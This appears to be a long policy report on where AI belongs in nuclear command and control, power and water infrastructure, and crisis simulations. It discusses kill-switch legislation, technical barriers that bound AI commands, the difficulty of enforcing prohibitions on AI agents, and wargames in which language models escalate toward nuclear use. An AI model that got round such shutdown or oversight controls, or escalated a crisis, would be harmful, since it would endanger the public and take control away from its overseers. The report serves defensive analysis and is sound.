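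Public accounts differ on how much nuclear command systems already use AI. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* reports that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. The accounts probably differ in part over what counts as AI. Hays points out that by the 1970s, software on American warning satellites was picking out missile plumes from the background.

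American commanders say they want more AI. Admiral Richard Correll, who now heads US Strategic Command, includes AI and autonomous systems in the current modernisation effort, according to Salem, in *STRATCOM*. Commanders want it mostly for speed, which Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command called "probably the most critical thing" on a 2025 panel described in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). Hays argues instead that a system that keeps working when damaged or deceived matters more than a fast one, because deterrence depends on being able to retaliate at all.

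### Maintenance and vetting

Predictive maintenance uses records of past failures to estimate when a part will fail, so crews can replace it shortly before then. The Air Force keeps maintenance data on the Minuteman III, its silo-based missile, in 60 disconnected systems. TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* reports that the Air Force wants a single AI interface to all of them because the missiles may have to serve decades longer than planned. On the panel that TWZ covered, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force hoped for similar predictions about communications equipment, which would help her service plan upgrades and avoid sudden outages.

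Hays rates this use low risk, and it meets most of Lin's conditions because industry already uses such tools, a technician can inspect the part, and the missile works without the software. Shanahan says AI may also add clear value at little risk in related uses, including weapon safety and warhead design.

Maintenance software could still do harm. A model that was wrong about one kind of part would be wrong about it in every missile, and an interface to 60 databases would show an intruder which missiles were in the worst condition. Technicians can guard against such errors by inspecting a sample of parts by hand. The Air Force can also run the software on a copy of the data, with no route back to the missiles, though it would still have to protect the copy.

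Lin also sees a use for AI in vetting. The Pentagon continuously evaluates people with nuclear duties for problems such as debt, drug misuse and security violations. AI could sift the large amount of information this produces and flag people for a human reviewer. Because few of these people are unreliable, most flags would probably be mistaken, so an officer should not lose a post because of a flag alone.

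### Intelligence analysis

General Anthony Cotton, who headed Strategic Command before Correll, complained in 2024 about terabytes of data that "would otherwise hit the floor". According to TWZ, he wanted AI to process surveillance material faster and track the state of his own forces. Such software can count vehicles at a missile base every day and flag changes, which no team of analysts could do for every base.

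Lin considers subjective assessments, such as a judgement about what a rival government intends, inherently risky and less suited to AI. People cannot check such a judgement the way they can check a vehicle count against a photograph. Hays rates automated sorting of information as medium risk because it changes what leaders see, and so may bias their decisions even when every item they see is accurate.

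Shanahan would keep today's language models out of all intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions because he considers them too brittle, skewed and opaque. Models have improved greatly since he wrote, which weakens his objection about brittleness more than the one about opacity. He is also concerned that the officials who brief the president may not know that AI had any part in an assessment, however good the models are. For example, an analyst working on conventional forces may use a language model to draft an assessment, which a second office may then quote in work that eventually reaches those officials.

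Suppose a model wrongly identifies a convoy as carrying nuclear warheads, and three agencies repeat the finding in their own reports. A reader would mistake this single finding for three independent confirmations. Shanahan therefore asks for explicit disclosure whenever generative AI is used in an assessment that supports nuclear options. Readers could then trace the three reports to one model, provided each agency passed the disclosure along. A workable limit would let AI search and count, require disclosure of its use, and leave conclusions about intent to named analysts.

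### Early warning

In early warning, AI would separate missiles from other objects and combine readings from several sensors. Hays describes efforts to distinguish real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight, and Missile Defense Agency experiments in tracking missiles through clutter. He considers using AI to monitor the sensors' health low-risk. He finds merging their data promising, but warns that automation built for speed may bypass the sensors that should corroborate a first report.

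The Pentagon is already looking for software that merges such data. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, has issued a call for proposals titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, open until 24 September 2026. The system would combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats. New data should appear on the display within five seconds, and ideally two. The software must show its reasoning, data sources and confidence level.

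The same call asks for a direct machine-to-machine link to "drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows", with or without an analyst in the loop. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the link as a tool for missile defence, where automation is useful because an interceptor may have to launch within seconds. But the nuclear warning system watches for many of the same missiles. If the armed forces later fed the merged picture into that system, a design suited to firing interceptors would supply evidence for a decision about nuclear retaliation.

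Shanahan accepts that better early warning could make nuclear relations more stable. Lin thinks AI might resolve conflicting signals faster but might also produce more false warnings of attack. None of the three would exclude AI from early warning altogether. The history of false alarms helps show which uses are justified.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning computer; according to Lin, someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found that they had detected no attack, and called off the alert within minutes.

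Lin argues that an AI responsible for integrating all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the exercise for a real attack. A realistic training tape contains the same data that sensors would produce in an attack, so the AI could not have detected the mistake from the data alone. This is true of an AI that received its data through the contaminated computer. An AI with its own connection to the sensors would have found no missiles, but so would a much simpler program that compared the screens with the sensors. The error came from the source of the data, so more training would not have prevented it.

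On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed submarine-launched missiles approaching, and the number kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. The command's duty officers telephoned NORAD, whose own sensors showed no sign of an attack, and the numbers at different command centres did not match. A chip had failed in a communications device at NORAD and was putting the digit 2 into routine messages in place of zeros. The fault came back three days later.

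Software that looked for unusual patterns would probably have flagged these messages, since real missiles do not appear and disappear at random. But ordinary error checking, already standard in 1980, would have detected the corrupted digits without machine learning.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile, then four more. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flames of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov dismissed the alarm because he reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and distrusted it, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

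Better recognition could have helped here, but probably not in 1983. The satellite system had been in service for only about a year, so its records would have included few or no reflections from that angle, and a model trained on them might have reported missiles with great confidence. A model trained today on decades of satellite data, including autumn sunlight over the American missile fields, would be much more likely to recognise the reflection.

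Training on past data helps most with the kinds of fault already in that data. In all three cases, people found the error by consulting something outside the part that had failed: the raw sensor readings, another command centre, or their own understanding of how a war might begin. An AI tool adds protection if it gives officers another such source, but reduces it if it replaces the sources they already have.

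### How much an alarm proves

Real attacks are so rare that most alarms from even an accurate system will be false. In a hypothetical example, the probability of an attack is one in a million at each assessment, the system detects 99% of attacks, and it raises an alarm in one of every 1,000 assessments when there is no attack.

In a billion assessments there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990. It would also raise about a million false alarms, so only about 0.1% of its alarms would be true. In general, if *p* is the probability of attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is true is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

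The table compares ways to improve on this, again per billion assessments. In the options with two sensors, the alarm sounds only if both report an attack.

| Arrangement | Attacks detected | False alarms | Probability that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| One sensor, with false alarms cut a hundredfold | 990 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors with the original error rates | 980 | 1,000 | 50% |
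| Two sensors with shared software | 980 | 500,000 | 0.2% |

Even if an AI developer cut false alarms a hundredfold, ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. Adding a second sensor of the original quality would reduce false alarms far more. If satellite and radar err independently, both will raise a false alarm in only one of a million assessments. However, a system that requires both to detect an attack would miss about 20 attacks out of 1,000, compared with ten for a single sensor.

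In the last row, the same AI processes both sensors' data, and the radar errs in half the cases where the satellite does. Both raise a false alarm in one of every 2,000 assessments, so an alarm from both is true only about 0.2% of the time. The second sensor has lost nearly all its value, but officers still see two separate instruments agree and may feel as sure as before.

Much weaker links between the sensors would also make joint alarms less reliable. If the radar repeated just 1% of the satellite's false alarms, the probability that a joint alarm was true would fall from 50% to about 9%. Better software doesn't necessarily make up for this. If a shared AI cut each sensor's false alarms a hundredfold but the radar still repeated half of the satellite's remaining ones, a joint alarm would be true about 16% of the time, compared with 50% for the two old, independent sensors.

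If a crisis raised the probability of attack to one in 1,000, a single sensor's alarm would be true about half the time. An attack would be 99.9% likely if independent sensors agreed, but only about 66% likely if sensors with shared software agreed. Because an alarm's reliability depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, analysts ask whether an attack makes sense politically, as Petrov did. Intelligence that exaggerates the danger therefore makes every later alarm look more convincing than it should.

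According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll*, a single command system already fuses American warning data from ground and space sensors. In his written answers, Correll favoured adding data from non-traditional sensors to make warnings more accurate. Additional sensors would help to the extent that their errors were independent, but putting all their data through one model would make those errors less independent.

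Using the same AI model to process data from several sensors can destroy the value of checking those sensors against each other. Armed forces could still use AI to clean up each sensor's data, preferably with different models trained on different data, and treat a merged picture as an extra aid. Officers would still need to see satellite and radar readings that had not passed through the shared model. Before any system that merges the data is approved, testers should measure how often the sensors are wrong at the same time, because accuracy figures for each sensor alone would not reveal the problem.

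### Attack assessment

Attack assessment involves more than detecting objects, because officers must report how confident they are that an attack is real. AI could calculate likely impact points, count the missiles and compare the pattern with known war plans. But it could also mislead officers by producing a single persuasive figure. A display that reads "99% match" may mean only that a heat source looks like a missile. As the arithmetic above shows, the probability of an attack can still be far from 99%.

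Hays rates automated threat assessment as high-risk when opaque or unverified models drive a launch-on-warning decision. He compares the danger to a 1988 incident in which the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with an advanced automated combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down. The comparison supports his point about haste better than it supports distrust of computers, because the Navy's investigation found that the ship's system had recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported it was descending.

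Assessment also fails most of Lin's conditions. A mistake could be catastrophic, there is very little time for review, and nobody can confirm whether an attack is real until warheads land or fail to. The danger of a mistaken assessment depends on the country's forces as well as its software. Lin notes that a state without vulnerable silo-based missiles would not have to launch on warning, so a false assessment would be less likely to start a war. The United States is not moving in that direction. Correll told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he opposed lowering the alert level of its land-based missiles.

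The sensible rule is to let AI calculate and leave judgment to people. AI could work out trajectories and impact points, since these follow from physics and analysts can test the results against past missile flights. People who have seen the separate sensor readings should set the confidence level that officers report to the president, and merely confirming the AI's figure would not be enough. Shanahan warns that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, is a particular danger under the stress of a crisis.

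### Strike planning

Cotton said in 2024 that if a president asked for an option that had not already been prepared, he might have to promise an answer in "a couple of hours", and that he would rather promise one in a couple of minutes. AI would help his staff prepare plans, and people would choose among them. TWZ quotes him insisting that he did not want anything like the computer in the film *WarGames*, which takes control of the American arsenal.

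Faster planning would be more useful in a slower crisis, such as a regional war in which an enemy had used a single nuclear weapon, than in a large missile attack. In the regional war, it might let a president spare a particular target, as Ford suggests. A president who has seven minutes to respond to incoming missiles cannot use an option that takes hours to prepare, and even one that takes two minutes would use up much of the time.

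Lin considers AI riskier for choosing targets in real time than for planning before a conflict, because only advance planning leaves time to check the results carefully. Planners might use it, for example, to find a cruise missile's best route to its target. Hays rates AI-assisted targeting as medium risk, since a model may misread the enemy's intentions or get priorities wrong. He still recommends using AI to help adapt nuclear plans and to assess which forces and communications have survived a first strike, as long as people make the decisions.

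This is more permissive than Kimball's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear target selection even in peacetime. Kimball's rule has the advantage of simplicity. Planners sometimes reuse old work in a hurry, so in a crisis they might use an AI-generated target list that was carefully reviewed in peacetime but whose assumptions are now out of date. But a ban on all AI in planning would exclude route calculations that people can verify and that have little to do with choosing whom to attack.

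A narrower rule would require people to choose every target but allow AI to compute routes, timing and expected casualties. Two teams should check the casualty estimates by different methods, because a president may choose an option based on them. Shanahan's disclosure rule would also apply if staff had used generative AI anywhere in the work.

Before adopting the software, officials should also ask whether something simpler could achieve the same result, such as more planners on duty or a larger set of prepared options. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no agreed way to compare AI with alternatives such as a change in doctrine. Giving up prompt retaliation, as Kimball proposes, would give the president more time than any planning software could.

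### Advice to the leader

An advisory system would go beyond planning and forecast what might happen next. Hays imagines something like a war game, run almost in real time, that uses intelligence to estimate how an opponent would react to each American move. It might reveal a diplomatic option that exhausted advisers had overlooked. He suggests that the display should give a leader the trade-offs between several courses of action, including some without any attack, rather than a single recommendation to accept or reject.

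Commanders describe their aims in similar terms and always leave the decision to a person. *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Cotton told an intelligence conference in 2024 that "AI will enhance our decision-making capabilities" but must never make the decisions. This assurance is useful, but it does not settle how much AI's advice should influence those decisions.

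Lin describes an extreme case that shows the weakness of promising only to keep a human in the loop. In it, an automated chain with no people in it would turn sensor data into a confident recommendation. The leader could judge that recommendation only by the AI's own output, and so would not have effective human control.

Predictions of an opponent's reaction are also very hard to test, because there is no record of how leaders behave after nuclear weapons start landing. An opponent who learned how the model worked could also try to manipulate it. Hays considers AI advice in a crisis high risk when events move fast and people treat the recommendations as authoritative. Shanahan wants leaders to know what role AI played in the intelligence and recommendations they receive, but he adds that a real crisis may leave no time to ask.

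Their arguments favour using such systems in exercises and peacetime study, where leaders and advisers can dispute the results and learn what the model leaves out. In a slow crisis, advisers might consult one alongside their own analysis. When the president has only minutes, it is better to close this function to AI, because nobody could examine the advice and people would be most likely to defer to it.

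### Message routing

Neuman wants AI to choose the fastest and most secure path for orders from the president to what he calls the "shooter". In a war, he expects signals to travel in a hundred directions, some of them over compromised links, and he told the panel that a human operator could not pick the safest one. Hays likewise thinks AI could detect jamming or a cyberattack and reroute messages faster than people could. Scharre and Depp cite AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command as an example of continuing progress.

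Routing software does not need the ability to read or change an order. Without the codes that crews check, it could hardly forge a launch order, but it could much more easily lose or delay a genuine message. That might stop the United States from retaliating, or stop an order to cancel a bomber mission from arriving in time.

Hays identifies a less obvious failure, in which software that rearranges communications leaves out a commander or adviser who should have taken part, and authority shifts in practice to whoever is still connected. He rates this medium risk. The same thing could happen if a defensive program cut off a command post because the post's traffic looked suspicious. Shanahan is especially wary of AI agents in such roles, because he expects that enforcing prohibitions on an agent will be far harder than directing it towards a task.

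If Neuman is right that operators cannot tell which route is safest, having a person approve the AI's choice would add little protection. He described the human role as making sure "that the data that's being transmitted is exactly right", which checks the message but not its route. Protection has to come from sending each order by several routes at once, including at least one that the AI does not control. AI could then choose among the additional routes, but it should not be able to remove a recipient or shut down the last link to a command post.

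### Launch

All three authors would close the launch decision to AI. Shanahan calls it "a distinctly human responsibility", and Lin finds using AI for it absurd. Hays puts AI-directed strikes without human authorisation at the top of his high-risk list. The commanders agree, and Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's senior staff officer for nuclear matters, told the 2025 panel that the president would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

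Lin goes too far in saying that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer launch nuclear weapons. In the automatic mode of Lowther and McGiffin's 2024 design, the system would authorise a response that the president had chosen in advance. Supporters could argue that a human had already made the decision. A rule against AI launch must therefore require a person to authorise each strike after learning of the specific attack that prompted it.

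The ban also has to cover functions that lead directly to a launch but aren't labelled as launch decisions. Hays gives two examples: a strike plan that an AI writes and forces carry out without senior review, and a program that detects false signals but has an automatic retaliation trigger attached. A ban on "AI launch decisions" might miss the second, since its developers could describe it as a defensive tool. Safer wording would forbid any AI output from starting, authorising or transmitting an attack by itself, whatever the system's main purpose.

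## Setting limits in power, water and other civilian infrastructure

Requiring a person to authorise every action suits nuclear launch, which should never happen, but it would bring a power grid to a halt. Machines in a grid or a waterworks make thousands of small adjustments an hour, too many for staff to approve. Limits on AI in civilian infrastructure therefore have to specify which kinds of software may act alone, on what equipment and within what bounds.

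### How plant control works

At a treatment works that adds chlorine to drinking water, a sensor measures the chlorine in the water leaving the works. A controller, a small industrial computer, compares the reading with a target and speeds up or slows down the pump that adds the chlorine. Operators follow readings from the whole works on screens in a control room, where they can change the target or control the pump manually. Engineers use the term "operational technology" for the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, to distinguish them from the office computers that handle bills and email.

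The works also has a separate safety system, with its own sensor, logic and valve. If the chlorine level passes a fixed limit, this system stops the dosing regardless of the controller's settings or the operators' instructions. It shares as little as possible with the ordinary controls, so that one fault cannot disable both.

Some safety systems have acted without people for decades. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from an International Society of Automation working group, describes circuit boards that could shut down an American nuclear reactor from full power in the 1990s without an operator. Engineers accepted this because they could test the boards' logic rigorously. Testing became harder when plants replaced the boards with digital controllers. Some specialists consider 20,000 lines the most code anyone can formally check, and the controllers' software was well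 over that.

AI could work at any level of a plant. The table uses the Purdue model, a standard way of ranking industrial equipment by its distance from the physical process. The AI uses it lists come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies in the United States and six allied countries.

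| Level | Equipment | Possible role for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, pumps, valves | Supplies the data that models learn from |
| 1 | Local controllers | A small model detects odd readings or helps hold a safe state |
| 2 | Control-room screens and supervisory software | A model alerts operators to early signs of a fault |
| 3 | Site-wide records and planning | A model predicts which pumps need maintenance and makes recommendations |
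| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents help with office work and analyse exported data |

Predictive models typically work at the lower levels, and language models in the business networks.

### From forecasts to commands

If a model only forecasts chlorine demand, someone may notice a bad forecast before the pump changes speed, but if it controls the pump, its mistakes take effect at once. CISA warns that such problems can escalate before operators notice them. Control also creates a feedback loop, because the model's actions change the readings it receives next. One bad command can push the plant into conditions absent from the training data, where the next command is likely to be worse.

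A forecast can still do damage if people act on it without checking it. ISA gives a fictional example in which a utility employee sets the maximum power for an electric-vehicle charging station. His AI assistant recommends a limit based on a machine-learning forecast, and he accepts it. The forecast is wrong, so the chargers overload the local power line, which disconnects and disrupts supply to the area.

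Jim was in the loop throughout, but he had no live data from the grid's control system to compare with the recommendation. The working group concludes that automatic checks and a link to that data would have warned him sooner. When deciding how much access to give an AI, operators should therefore count the independent checks between its output and the equipment, and a person who can see only that output barely counts as one.

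### The suppliers' bright line

The working group included staff from equipment makers such as ABB, Honeywell, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric, and from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards. The group proposed a "bright line" for generative AI in industrial control, but its briefing is not an official ISA position.

| Importance of the equipment | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
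|---|---|---|
| Highest: failure could cause cascading blackouts or endanger a reactor | Guides an operator, who decides | May act alone |
| Middle: moderate consequences | Suggests actions to an operator, who decides | May act alone |
| Lowest | May take limited actions alone | May act alone |

These tiers match categories that American regulators already use, so a utility would not have to reclassify its equipment. The group also wants specialists to attack the AI systems in the top two tiers to find their weaknesses.

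The group separates the two kinds of AI because generative models are not deterministic, meaning the same input can produce different outputs. It considers other machine learning deterministic enough to test. But a deterministic system can still be wrong, and it will repeat its mistake if given the same data. The forecast that misled Jim came from a support vector machine, an older machine-learning method that the group would allow to act alone.

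CISA notes that engineers usually build randomness into language models. They could reduce it, but a slight change in the wording of a request might still change the answer. Some of the machine learning that the group would trust adjusts itself with use, so test results from January may not apply to the software running in June. Operators can avoid this by freezing a model and repeating the tests after every update.

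A better criterion is how thoroughly engineers can test a system across the inputs it might receive. A model that reads six sensors has far fewer possible inputs than one that accepts any text. The group's line roughly follows this distinction, so it is a useful starting point, but a large neural network that controls a substation shouldn't pass merely because it generates no text.

CISA is more cautious. It asks operators to limit active control by any kind of AI without a human in the loop, and advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The ISA group would accept machine learning that acts alone inside advanced safety systems. CISA's approach works well for a reservoir, where levels change over hours. It is less useful for electrical faults, which develop too fast for anyone to approve a response. For these faults, operators have to choose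 between keeping AI out and relying on technical barriers.

### Technical barriers

CISA's guidance begins with whether a plant needs AI, since an established tool may do the job with less risk. If the plant adopts AI, engineers have several ways to restrict it.

Operators separate a plant's control network from the office network and the internet, and route any necessary traffic through a guarded zone between them. Separation matters more now that AI agents have broken into outside systems. Some industrial devices now contain AI that needs an internet connection, so equipment suppliers can unintentionally undermine the separation. CISA advises buyers to ask whether such products can work without that connection and to insist on a way to turn off the AI features.

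A one-way data link can send a plant's readings to an outside AI but cannot carry commands back, even if someone hacks the AI. The link does not protect the data once it has left the plant, and CISA warns that attackers could use a large collection of plant data to plan more precise damage. It also does not stop an employee from acting on bad advice from the AI.

**Fixed bounds on commands.** The ISA briefing describes a method engineers developed for certain very high-impact systems. They surrounded a complex digital controller with a much simpler device that they could test fully and that kept the controller within safe limits. At the waterworks, such a device could refuse any chlorine target outside a set range, no matter why the AI requested it.

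Limits on individual commands may not be enough. Suppose an AI can change each vehicle charger's demand by at most 100 kilowatts. If it raised demand by that amount at 5,000 chargers at once, total demand would jump by 500 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power station. Engineers therefore also need to limit the total change and how quickly it can happen.

If the AI fails, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control. CISA recommends deciding in advance how badly the AI must perform before the plant makes that switch. It also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it, and suggests training them to check the AI against other sensors and their own senses. Regular drills with the AI switched off would show whether the fallback works. They also reduce the savings from using AI, because the plant has to keep enough trained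 people to run it by hand.

Limits can loosen gradually even where the barriers work. The ISA briefing describes a scenario in which grid operators find their AI tools helpful, come to depend on them, and eventually let them control breakers because the tools have proved faster and less prone to error. To keep this from happening by default, a utility could treat every increase in access as a new safety decision, with its own tests and a named person responsible for approving it.

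### A worked example: forecasting load

Suppose a regional grid operator wants a better forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand. A one-way link copies past demand and weather readings to a server outside the control network, where an AI produces 24 numbers, one for each hour.

The forecast returns by a separate route. A simple program accepts only a file containing 24 numbers, which leaves almost no room for hidden commands. It also compares the numbers with an older statistical model's forecast and alerts staff if the two differ by more than 5% for any hour. For 6 p.m., the AI forecasts 9,000 megawatts and the older model forecasts 9,400. The difference is about 4%, so the program raises no alert.

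Operators arrange 9,000 megawatts of generation and keep another 800 in reserve. Demand reaches 9,500. Both forecasts were too low, and the check missed the problem, but the reserve covers the 500-megawatt shortfall. Operators could also see demand rising above the forecast during the afternoon and start more power stations.

If the same AI could open breakers, it might mistake a faulty reading for an overload and disconnect a healthy line within a fraction of a second. Its power would shift to neighbouring lines. If that overloaded them, their protective relays would disconnect them too, and the failure could spread. Spare generation might not help, because the electricity would have no route to customers. The operator therefore gives the AI no connection to the breakers and lets the relays act on their own measurements.

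The forecast is safe to use only while the reserve is large enough to cover its errors. If the AI performed well for two years and managers cut the reserve to 300 megawatts to save money, the same error would leave the grid 200 megawatts short. The AI's mistakes would matter more even though its permissions hadn't changed. Any review of an AI's access should therefore cover the safety margins around it as well as the software.

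### What the law requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act classifies safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk. Its introductory recitals describe these as systems that directly protect equipment or people but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function, such as systems for monitoring water pressure. On that reading, software that balances electricity supply and demand might escape the high-risk rules because a grid can't run without balancing, even though an error could cause a blackout.

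High-risk systems may still operate, but their providers must manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The EU originally planned to apply these duties from 2 August 2026. To Vima's *EU delays high-risk AI rules to 2027 after tech pushback* reports that the European Commission proposed delaying them for uses including utilities and road traffic. According to Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes*, the proposal tied the start to the availability of technical standards and other support, but required it to be no later than 2 December 2027.

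*EU AI Act high-risk deadline moved to 2 December 2027* reports that the EU's member governments gave final approval to the delay on 29 June 2026. The duties for critical infrastructure do not apply yet. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Omnibus Deal Creates Industrial Safety Gap* adds that AI built into regulated products such as machinery and lifts has until 2 August 2028. A waterworks could face the December 2027 deadline for its pressure-monitoring software and the August 2028 deadline for AI inside a machine it buys.

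In the United States, NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards set enforceable security rules for the high-voltage grid. In Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, grid security blogger Tom Alrich explains that the standards neither permit nor forbid AI, because NERC wrote almost all of them before generative AI became important. The standards apply to systems whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes, so they would clearly cover an AI that could open a breaker.

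In Alrich's reading, a language model that only advises an authorised employee does not qualify, because the employee stands between the model and the grid. This reasoning makes sense for a day-ahead forecast but is less convincing in an emergency, when an operator might follow the advice within seconds. Alrich makes an exception for people who would blindly follow an AI's instructions.

The standards also require background checks and training for people who have access to important grid systems. Alrich describes how some grid-security specialists considered changing this rule so that AI agents could qualify for access as employees do, an idea he strongly opposes. A background check is useful because a person's record gives some evidence of how they will behave, but an agent's supplier can change the underlying model overnight.

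These standards bind the companies that own and run the grid, but not their equipment suppliers. ISA reports that most of the 16 sectors the US government considers critical have no regulator with enforceable rules, and operators there follow "best practices". CISA's guidance is also voluntary.

### Kill switches

Some lawmakers want the government to be able to stop an AI model after trouble starts. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the US Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against models that could cause catastrophic harm. Officials could slow a model down, limit who may use it, suspend it or shut it down, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office. A company that ignored a shutdown order could face penalties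 of up to $20 million a day.

The bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A small model that a utility trained to control its own pumps would fall far below these thresholds, yet it could do serious local damage.

In Britain, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed similar "last-resort" powers as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres and widely used AI systems. Ministers would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services. Companies would have to install the necessary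 equipment and practise shutdowns, and ministers would have to report to Parliament within seven days of using the power.

The UK government rejected the idea of an AI kill switch in September, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government reasoned that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere. This objection is fair when the danger is an attack from abroad, but weaker when the faulty AI is working inside a British utility, where disconnecting it could stop the harm.

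A more general problem is that a blackout can spread in seconds or minutes, while a minister has to learn of the danger, find the cause and issue an order. A plant's own barriers work before anyone understands what is happening. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations that use AI agents to be able to "pull the plug" themselves, which would at least remove the wait for a government order.

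Shutting down an AI model nationwide could itself cause an emergency. If hundreds of utilities and hospitals depended on the model, they would all lose it at once, and ministers might hesitate to give the order. A kill switch is more usable if staff can run these services manually, because the services could then continue without the AI.

Kidron's separate "red lines" clause would apply earlier, requiring some AI services to get approval from Britain's AI Security Institute before release. Approval would depend on proof that the service could not perform certain actions, including attacking critical infrastructure autonomously. Such proof would be hard to provide, since the skills needed to find and repair weaknesses in a network are also useful for attacking it. Compliance with an access limit is easier to check, because it depends on whether a particular model is connected to a particular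 pump.

The government has since proposed its own clause. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says it would give officials broad powers to inspect AI companies, including those abroad, and require tests of their models. The law could cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model. Smith objects that Parliament has had little time to examine the clause and that regulation already delays access to some new models, which British companies need for cyber defence. For infrastructure, the clause's advantage over a kill switch is that officials could look for faults before an emergency.

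### The case for letting AI act faster

Keeping AI away from controls does harm if AI could have prevented a disaster. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, points to the power cut that hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025, which caused at least eight deaths and billions of euros in damage. He argues that AI could respond to signs of an overload within milliseconds, manage batteries better and detect warning signs in ageing transformers. AI could also save money. Britain's grid operator spends more than £3 billion a year balancing supply and demand, partly because staff cannot tell exactly how close the system is to failure, so they keep extra power stations running.

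Simple relays already react in milliseconds, but each responds mainly to conditions nearby. AI might coordinate many devices, for example by drawing on batteries across a region before relays disconnect lines. How much this would have helped in the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal is uncertain. The Spanish government's investigators blamed a voltage surge that the system had too little capacity to control, and adding conventional voltage-control equipment would also address that.

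Dalrymple accepts that today's AI is not safe enough for this work. Tests cover only a tiny fraction of the situations a grid might face, and fixing one fault can create another. He leads a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency that aims for mathematical guarantees instead. Engineers would first write safety requirements, such as a minimum voltage, as equations and build a mathematical model of the grid. A powerful AI would then produce a narrower controller and a proof that the controller meets those requirements. A separate program would check the proof before anyone installed the controller, and monitors would keep checking that the real grid still matched the model.

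When he wrote in June 2025, researchers were still developing the mathematical languages this requires. Since then, AI has become much better at writing proofs that computers can check, so describing the grid accurately may now be the harder part. A proof that assumes accurate sensors gives no protection when a hacker falsifies their readings. If a monitor detects that the grid no longer matches the model, a simpler system has to take over within milliseconds, which is too fast for a person.

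Alrich argues against the wider case on the grounds that nobody can fully audit a large language model or be sure they have fixed a fault in it. He concludes that an AI agent should never control equipment that operates the grid, because the grid needs "100% certainty". No relay or human operator meets that standard. Dalrymple gives the example of the nuclear industry, which often requires the chance of dangerous failure to be below one in 10,000 a year, a strict limit but not zero. Alrich's objection is stronger as a point about measurement, because engineers can estimate how often a relay fails but have no comparable way to estimate how often a language model will report an emergency that isn't happening.

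His objection applies less to the narrow controllers that Dalrymple proposes, because engineers could use a separate program to check their proofs and would not have to trust the AI that wrote them. At first, such a controller could just record the commands it would have given while conventional systems ran the grid. Engineers could then let it manage a few batteries, with fixed limits on their total output. The recordings would reveal obvious mistakes, but only the live trial would show how the grid responds to the controller's commands.

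## Testing how AI models and the people who use them behave in a crisis

Engineers can test a grid controller on recordings of a real grid, but there are no recordings of a nuclear war, so researchers have to invent crises to study how AI would behave in the lead-up to one. Some put language models in charge of imaginary countries and count how often the models escalate. Others give people a military task along with AI advice and count how often bad advice leads them into error. Both kinds of experiment matter, because a model that only advises does harm only if someone acts on its advice.

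### The first games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for much of the later work. In each game, one language model played the leaders of eight countries with different histories and goals. On each of 14 simulated days, every country could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. A second model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (a calm situation, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran ten games for each combination.

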